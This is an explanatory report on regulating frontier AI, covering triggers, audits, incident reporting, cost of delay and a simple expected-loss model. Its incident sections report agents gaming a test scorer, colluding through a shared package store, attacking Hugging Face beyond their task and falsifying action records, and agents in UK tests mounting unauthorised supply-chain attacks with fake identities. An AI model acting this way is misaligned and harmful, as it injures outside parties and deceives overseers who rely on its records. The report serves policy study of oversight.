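# When outside oversight of powerful proprietary AI should begin: regulation, innovation and the choice of threshold

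## Outside oversight of proprietary AI and the question of when it starts

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence means that people the developer does not control, such as a regulator, a state testing institute or an independent auditor, check its models or practices. The debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable of these and keep the models and most of the evidence about them private.

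Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how early outside oversight of proprietary AI should begin. People who favour an early start argue that a sufficiently powerful system could do irreversible harm, so checks that begin only after the harm would come too late. People who favour waiting argue that checks take time and money and could hold back research of great benefit, and that lawmakers do not yet know which systems are dangerous. Whichever view prevails, a law needs a trigger, which is the condition that brings a model or its developer under oversight.

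### How developers build a frontier model

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert panel's survey of research for governments. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they run this data through a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the real data and adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights, or parameters) to reduce the error. Pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

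Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. Most of the usefulness comes from a second stage, in which developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Human raters supply the reward for some tasks, while in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

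Developers alternate between this training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let the model search the web or carry out long tasks. The first people to use the resulting system are often the company's own staff, who can use it for months before the company releases the model to customers or even decides whether to. After release, the developer keeps updating the model without repeating the expensive first stage. An outsider who examines a system in March may therefore know little about the system with the same name in June.

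### What outsiders cannot see

A proprietary AI model stays on its developer's computers, unlike a model whose weights are published, which anyone with enough hardware can run and examine. Outsiders send a proprietary model requests through a website or programming interface, so they can test its behaviour but can't inspect its workings, its training data or the developer's unpublished tests. Even testing its behaviour depends on the developer's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, noted that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection from such consequences.

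The same report drew on an index that scored 14 large developers in 2024 on how much they disclosed. On average, they earned 32% for the sources of their data, 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for mitigating those risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. These scores predate California's disclosure law and measure only what a company publishes, not how safely it behaves. Access to a model would not, by itself, give outsiders the information they lack either. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of how litigants and others try to obtain evidence from AI companies, lists seven sources of imbalance, including expertise and technical infrastructure as well as models and data. A court or regulator could receive a model's weights and still lack the staff and tools to learn anything from them.

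Outsiders know least about the models that AI companies use only internally. In December 2026 Anthropic published measurements that included three internal models, dating from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, none of the three had been released to the public, and the November model scored well above the best model Anthropic had released. The public learned of them because the company chose to publish a chart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes regular reporting on how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the AI agents working in the company, and how the company divides its computing power.

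Critics of secrecy partly accept companies' reasons for it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets a few outsiders see what the public cannot. It has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Outsiders with continuing access of this kind are called embedded evaluators.

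The limits of the arrangement are already visible in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they cannot retrace METR's reasoning, and METR itself thought that much of the redacted evidence allowed more than one interpretation.

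### Forms of oversight, from light to heavy

**Published safety plans** place the lightest burden on developers. A company publishes a document stating which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen developers promised such plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California has since made transparency about them a legal duty. Many plans rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model gives novices real help in making a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten security and restrict what users can do with it. Some plans promise stronger action. The version of OpenAI's plan summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a "Critical" level at which the company would halt development until its safeguards met a set standard. The weakness of these plans is that the company usually sets the level, runs the test and decides whether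 the model has passed. There are still few outside assessments of whether companies follow their plans, and research on earlier voluntary promises found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

**Incident reporting** rules require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Bommasani and colleagues take aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity as models, and note that designers of such a system must specify which events count, what a report contains, who has to file it and who may read it. They would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The duty places little burden on a company until an incident occurs. However, it depends on the company noticing the incident and admitting it, and the evidence from vaccines suggests that many people fail to report even where the law requires it.

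In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI **audit** as a third party's rigorous verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor might examine the inside of the model, the training process, the allocation of compute and the records of decisions, and might interview staff. They argue that public disclosure cannot replace audits because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want audits to cover internal use as well as products, since a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

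An audit's value depends on its depth, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Unless a law attaches consequences to an audit's findings, the developer may also carry on as before.

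Audits of frontier AI developers in the United States have so far depended largely on promises. On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

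**State testing before release** makes a government body responsible for examining the model. The developer must give testers access to a finished or nearly finished model, and time to work, before customers get it. Testers learn much less from a brief look through the public interface than from weeks with a version that lacks its safety filters. The terms of access therefore matter as much as the duty to submit a model, and so does whether the model must pass. If the testers can only advise, the company loses some time and perhaps some reputation, but if they can block the release, the test is in effect a licensing requirement.

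**Licences** require a developer to get an authority's approval before training or releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine. Under every lighter form of oversight, the developer may proceed unless someone stops it. The authority can attach conditions to its approval and can withdraw it. People who worry about innovation object most strongly to licensing because a delayed decision blocks the developer just as a refusal would.

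Actual proposals mix these forms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketches legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems), and deliberate pacing of the whole frontier. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the law would bind him too. The speed limits and pacing go beyond checking because they would restrict how fast a company may advance even if it passed every audit.

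### Trigger, timing and weight

People who argue about "early regulation" are often arguing about different questions: what brings a developer under oversight, when in a model's life the oversight applies (before training, during internal use, at release or afterwards), and how much it demands. The claim that regulation would strangle research is about how much oversight demands, since having to send a ministry an annual report would hardly hinder research. The claim that the day of release is too late is about timing. The complaint that nobody can yet tell which models are dangerous is about what should bring a developer under oversight.

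When oversight starts and how much it demands are largely separate choices. A law could require any company planning a very large training run to notify a regulator and publish a safety plan, and ask nothing more. Another could leave developers entirely alone until they wanted to sell a model, then require a licence. A small company might much prefer the notification law, even though it begins sooner. But the choice of trigger does limit how early oversight can start. A rule based on compute can apply before training begins, because developers can estimate the compute in advance, while a rule based on test results has to wait until there is a model to test.

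Most triggers are thresholds, which Bommasani and colleagues define as simple decision rules that compare some quantity with a set value and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are already common in regulation. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones, and labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from some record-keeping. Thresholds are also crude, because most risks rise gradually rather than at a single point, and because lawmakers have to choose a measurable quantity even when the danger depends partly on things they cannot measure.

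### Capacity-based triggers and their alternatives

A capacity-based trigger depends on how powerful a system is, regardless of who owns it or what it is for. The best-known examples are the training-compute thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a since-rescinded US executive order.

A use-based trigger depends instead on what the system is used for. South Korea's framework law sets requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, and Colorado passed a law that placed a duty of care on developers and deployers of systems that make decisions about people, such as in hiring. A harm-based trigger starts oversight only after harm occurs, as with a lawsuit after an injury or an investigation after a plane crash.

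Suppose that a hospital uses a frontier model to sort patients by urgency, a games studio uses the same model to write dialogue, and the developer's own engineers use it to design the next model. A use-based law on medicine covers only the hospital. A harm-based law applies to no one until something goes wrong. A capacity-based law covers the developer, including its engineers' work, which involves no patient, customer or product. This coverage is the main attraction of capacity-based law for people who worry most about what happens inside the companies. But such a law would not cover a simple program that ranks job applicants, even if it treated thousands of them unfairly, and it would impose the full set of duties on a powerful model that did only harmless work. Capacity measures what a system could do, while many everyday harms depend more on the setting in which it is used. A legislature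 can use several kinds of trigger for different dangers.

"Capacity" can mean what a system can do or how much computing went into it. For years the two rose together, because developers improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more data, but they are now less closely linked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from the second stage of training and from extra computing during use, which a count of training operations leaves out. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, yet OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. If so, a FLOP threshold set between the two models' training totals would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

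## The case for starting before serious harm is shown

People who want early oversight argue that if an AI model were about to cause a catastrophe, governments would probably learn of it too late to act. This argument does not require proof that today's models are that dangerous. It rests on four claims: some harms are irreversible, developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, competition rewards speed, and overseers need time to learn their work.

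### Why waiting for proof could be too late

Waiting for harm before acting can work when the harm is limited and someone can stop it, but nobody can recall an engineered virus or stolen model weights that criminals have copied. Less dramatic harms can also be hard to reverse. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

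Proof of danger would have to come largely from the companies that build the AI. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which researchers and regulators can buy, take apart and test using publicly known science. Academic scientists cannot reproduce the largest AI models in their laboratories. In Hadfield's view, the only people who might know the answers to some of the main questions about AI risk are company employees who have agreed to keep secrets.

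Competition gives these companies a reason to hurry. A developer that spends an extra month on testing bears the whole cost in lost sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes one source's estimate that independent evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the incentive to shorten testing.

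Even with full access, a new authority would not know at first what to look for. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose heavy rules for now, but they note that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately.

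This argument depends mostly on the claim that some harms from AI would be irreversible. If people could undo every harm, secrecy, haste and inexperience would be ordinary regulatory problems that a government could correct after the first accident.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that accept all four steps still face what researchers call the evidence dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that AI changes so fast that a government acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. Gathering more data does not necessarily resolve the dilemma. In the view of a United Nations scientific panel, summarised in UN India's *AI explained*, the technology may already have moved on by the time policymakers have enough reliable evidence.

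There are precedents for regulating both too early and too late. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Such laws are also hard to change, because companies and agencies organise themselves around them. As precedents for acting too late, Winter and Bullock point to institutions that underestimated exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

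One response is to begin with rules meant mainly to produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues read California's frontier AI law this way. In their account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain some power to verify the companies' claims. Since 2023, Hadfield has proposed a similar measure, a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, which tests they ran and what they know of its dangers. They would not have to meet any safety standard. The proposal would have set the first threshold just above the largest model then available, because the government had no knowledge of models beyond that size, whether or not danger began there.

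The register would let the government quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration, because commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered. More information would not, however, settle how much evidence justifies a heavier rule. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on machine learning. Yet Bengio and Hinton think governments should act immediately against existential risks from AI, while LeCun thinks such fears are ridiculous.

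### A simple model of waiting

A small calculation with invented numbers can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose oversight costs society C and prevents a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p. A government can start oversight now or wait until there is a warning. If the danger is real, a warning arrives in time with probability q.

Starting now loses C whether or not the danger is real. Waiting loses nothing if the danger is imaginary. If it is real, the government pays C when the warning comes in time and suffers H when it does not. The expected loss from waiting is therefore:

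p[qC + (1 − q)H]

Suppose the cost of oversight (C) is 1, the size of the harm (H) is 100 and its probability (p) is 5%, and let q be the chance that a warning comes in time to prevent it. If q is 80%, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100), or 1.04, slightly more than the 1 lost by starting now. If q is 95%, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.30. The two policies break even when q is about 81%, so people who agree on C, H and p can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely a timely warning is.

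In the model so far, oversight works perfectly. If it averts only half the harm, a government that starts now loses 1 for certain and still faces a 5% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 3.5. With q at 80%, the expected loss from waiting is 3.04, so waiting becomes the better choice. The break-even value of q falls to about 61%.

| Share of harm averted | Chance of a timely warning (q) | Loss from starting now | Loss from waiting |
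|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All | 95% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Half | 80% | 3.50 | 3.04 |
| Half | 50% | 3.50 | 3.78 |

With these numbers, if oversight prevents a fifth of the harm or less, starting early is never better than waiting, even if no warning ever comes. Anyone who favors early oversight therefore has to show both that warnings are unreliable and that the proposed oversight would prevent much of the harm. Many arguments for acting early support only the first claim.

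A larger harm strengthens the case for starting now. If H is 1,000 instead of 100 and oversight is fully effective, starting now is better unless q exceeds about 98%. This helps explain why talk of warning signs does so little to reassure people who fear human extinction. A warning counts toward q only if people notice it, understand it and respond before the harm occurs, so a government that sees the danger clearly but spends three years drafting a law may have no timely warning.

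### Economic models of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study a related choice with a fuller model. An economy can move its sectors, one by one, from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, in which case some sectors that have adopted it could not switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster is possible, but each year without one makes that less likely. The belief that a disaster will come, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive.

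A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment (μλ), times the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η), times the long-run value of what society would lose. At first, only the sectors with the smallest potential damage pass this test. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and other sectors follow. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

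In one worked example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it is expected in 20 years, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years; if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities, and because its future benefits are so large that a short delay loses relatively little of them. Private firms would adopt it faster, since they count only the part of the damage that falls on them.

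These results assume that damage from the technology exceeds its benefit once disaster strikes, and that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society more, or increase the risk, and that faster adoption might be optimal if regulation could prevent misuse. They also assume that the rate λ is constant. This may be too optimistic for AI, because a year without disaster from weak models is poor evidence about the much stronger models of the following year.

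The model supports the idea that caution can be worthwhile even when the expected benefits are very large, but it concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, so it does not directly show when outsiders should start inspecting developers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a more active policy because their model allows experiments to reduce the uncertainty. A regulator first decides whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a trial, such as a limited public test or an attempt by experts to make it misbehave. The regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. If trials are informative, a government need not wait decades for reassurance, but somebody must have the authority to require them.

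### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents must attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

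The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, and some worked out how to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

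Outsiders learned a good deal about this incident, but on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR stated that, except where the account said so, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. METR also said it worried that its findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

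According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Rules that apply only to products would not have covered it.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, its co-chair, says researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead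 agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. The summary gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

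*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so drew attention away from the well-tested remedy of holding companies liable. This criticism weakens the claim that the incident calls for a new kind of law. It weakens the case for outside checks less, because an inspector could have looked for poor isolation between agents whether the fault lay in the model or in the company. Liability also begins after harm, so to prevent harm it would have to deter a company that does not yet know what its agents will do.

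Both sides can cite the incident as evidence about q. It caused little damage and, as a timely warning should, alerted the world before a more capable group of agents could do worse. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The response so far has also been mild. In the United States, it includes the White House accord of September 2026, which created no legal duties. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating the intentions of developers or users.

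### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, observed similar behaviour. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 that staff ran 122 times across seven models. Staff had allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

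The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build on. An agent wrote malicious code for a public project and used several invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI cautioned that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people.

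AISI then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly in a setting simulated entirely by other language models, with no connection to the real world. The testers again turned off the cyber classifiers (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra was told only to complete a cybersecurity test, and it carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). AISI found a lower rate of unauthorised attacks in two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

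The figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to resemble earlier incidents and public users get a version with the filters on. Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. According to the AI news publication Transformer, AISI observed that the model often considered this possibility, but replied that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting against real targets. A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is therefore only limited reassurance about how it would treat real targets.

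OpenAI reported a seemingly conflicting result from its own testing. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two findings can both be true, since a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse when its task is hacking. Together they show how much a judgement of a model's safety can depend on who chooses the test.

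The models are also becoming better at cyberattacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, solved a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no weaknesses. The 2026 evidence establishes that frontier agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested, and that their technical ability to carry out such actions is growing. It does not establish that they could defeat determined defenders on a large scale, or how likely they are to try outside tests.

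AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This supports the claim that overseers need practice before the stakes are high. It also shows that an overseer can create danger by testing a model, a risk that the simple calculation above leaves out.

### Arguments for a later or lighter start

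Some people who now favour strong action think it would have been premature a few years ago. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their dangers was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

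Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and the tests described above do not measure anything on that scale. The industry-wide limits he wants would also restrain Anthropic's competitors.

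Amodei's argument about 2023 is persuasive as an objection to slowing down, because the benefit of a pause depends on what people can learn during it. In the simple model, a pause in 2023 would have had some downside and prevented very little harm. But outside oversight could still have been useful then. Governments could have used those years to hire staff, secure access to models and practise investigating accidents, all without delaying any training runs. Amodei says that Anthropic has long advocated regulation, and his present plan includes embedded evaluators as a first step.

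The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the need for exceptional measures. They describe AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, powerful but likely to change society over decades because people and institutions need time to adapt to it. On this view, a more capable model does not immediately have more power over the world. Employers, safety rules and ordinary human caution slow its effects, which gives society time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, rather than drastic restrictions on development.

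In the simple model, this amounts to a belief that q is high and p is low. The slow spread of AI through hospitals or banks would support that belief for harms that arise from use in those places. Slow adoption offers less protection against an agent that escapes from a test, because the Hugging Face attackers needed no customer to adopt them. Defenders of the view can answer that this failure was ordinary too, since better isolation of the agents would have prevented much of it. They can also cite the maintainer who rejected AISI's malicious code as an example of society's existing defences working. Hadfield rejects the "normal technology" description for a different reason, arguing that AI will disrupt the legal and regulatory methods that governments would normally use to control it.

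Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a policy meant to make sense under either view. The government would avoid burdensome rules in the short term while spending heavily on its ability to regulate later. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will be as consequential as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, though what it will be like is deeply uncertain. They also assume that its military importance will eventually require some government oversight, and that capable institutions take a long time to build. Because the stakes are so high, they would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure.

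They reject a wholly hands-off policy by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Governments may have regulated nuclear power too heavily, but nobody sensible would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. They also reject a strict precautionary rule that would require developers to prove a system safe before building it. That rule could block AI that might prevent a war or a pandemic, and research would continue in authoritarian countries anyway.

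The proposal is closer to early oversight than it may appear. An agency cannot become competent without information from the companies, so it needs some disclosure duties from the start, and Winter and Bullock would give it access to that information. They disagree with people who want early licensing mainly about how heavy the first duties should be. In the simple model, suppose that preparation adds 0.1 to the loss and raises q from 80% to 95%, and that oversight averts all of the harm once it begins. The expected loss is then about 0.40, well below the 1 from starting full oversight now and the 1.04 from waiting unprepared. If the government learns nothing useful from preparing, q stays at 80% and the loss is 1.14, the worst of the three.

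The strategy therefore relies on officials recognising when preparation is no longer enough. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, before the summer's incidents. An official who sees those incidents mainly as computer security lapses would keep preparing, while one who shares the UN panel's more serious concern might conclude that binding rules are now needed.

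## How oversight could hold back beneficial research

The simple model of waiting gives oversight a single cost, C. Opponents of early rules believe that C is much larger than supporters admit. Besides developers' spending on compliance, they count delayed releases, research that nobody dares to begin, exposed trade secrets and ground lost to foreign rivals. Some of these costs fall on every developer and others mostly on small ones, so C depends heavily on the choice of trigger.

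### Who makes the argument

President Trump makes this argument in the broadest terms. On 19 November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation" instead. The difference matters because a strict domestic law would be robust without being globalist. The second version is closer to what Trump told the United Nations in September, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

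In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. But Londoño also wants a single federal statute to replace a costly patchwork of state rules, as set out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that self-regulation leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

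Some technologists who are sceptical of new rules in general still accept many specific ones. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on each industry's existing laws. But Lorica supports access for independent evaluators, security requirements for training and reports of serious incidents, and calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise". Lorica is more doubtful about a pause on recursive self-improvement, because nobody has said whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program.

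### What a delay could cost

AI systems already do research that would have taken people years. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that one researcher supervised dozens of agents, which wrote the proof in 11 days. In October Axiom Math announced that its agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents found mistakes in it, most of them small.

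A six-week delay usually does little harm in mathematics, but it can harm patients who are waiting for a treatment. Suppose a new model leads to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a review makes the drug arrive 45 days later, about 1,200 people die whom it would have saved. Nobody could identify them, so a regulator would face little blame for their deaths, but it would face a great deal for approving a dangerous model.

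The calculation assumes that only the newest model could have found the drug and that every later step is delayed by the same 45 days. If an older model could have found it, or if the drug then waits a year for a place in a clinical trial, the loss from the review is much smaller. But losses can accumulate. An article in Lawfare points out that new ideas build on earlier ones, so slower innovation now also slows later progress.

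### Compliance bills and established companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers to read the law, staff to write the reports and an auditor to check them, whether it has fifty employees or five thousand. Suppose that this work costs $5 million a year:

| Developer's yearly budget | Compliance bill | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | 25% |
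| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% |

The cost of oversight might force the smallest developer to dismiss a quarter of its researchers, while the largest would barely be affected. A large company would probably pay more because it has more models to audit, but even a bill ten times as high would take only 0.5% of its budget. State laws add to the burden on small companies if each state requires a different report. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that states had started to harmonise their approaches, which would reduce the duplication.

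Established companies may therefore benefit from rules that seem to burden them. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this argument to requiring approval before release. It says companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the costs much more easily than startups. It also says economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023.

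A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers, as some laws do with a revenue test. An exemption creates a smaller problem, because a growing company might hold back a training run to stay below the limit. The behaviour of large AI companies is mixed evidence for the theory that they want rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have applied almost entirely to companies of their size.

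### Delay to a release and delay to research

One proposed bill would provide 45 days of access, which is a long time given how often frontier developers now release models. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and must wait 45 days before releasing each one. If it works on the next model during the review, it still releases about six models a year, but each is 45 days late. For three-quarters of the year, it has a finished model that its customers cannot use. If it finishes a model every 90 days, this is true for half the year.

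The result is much worse if the company cannot start on the next model until the review ends. A 60-day cycle then becomes a 105-day cycle, and the company produces about three and a half models a year instead of six. A 90-day cycle becomes a 135-day cycle, and the company produces fewer than three models a year instead of four.

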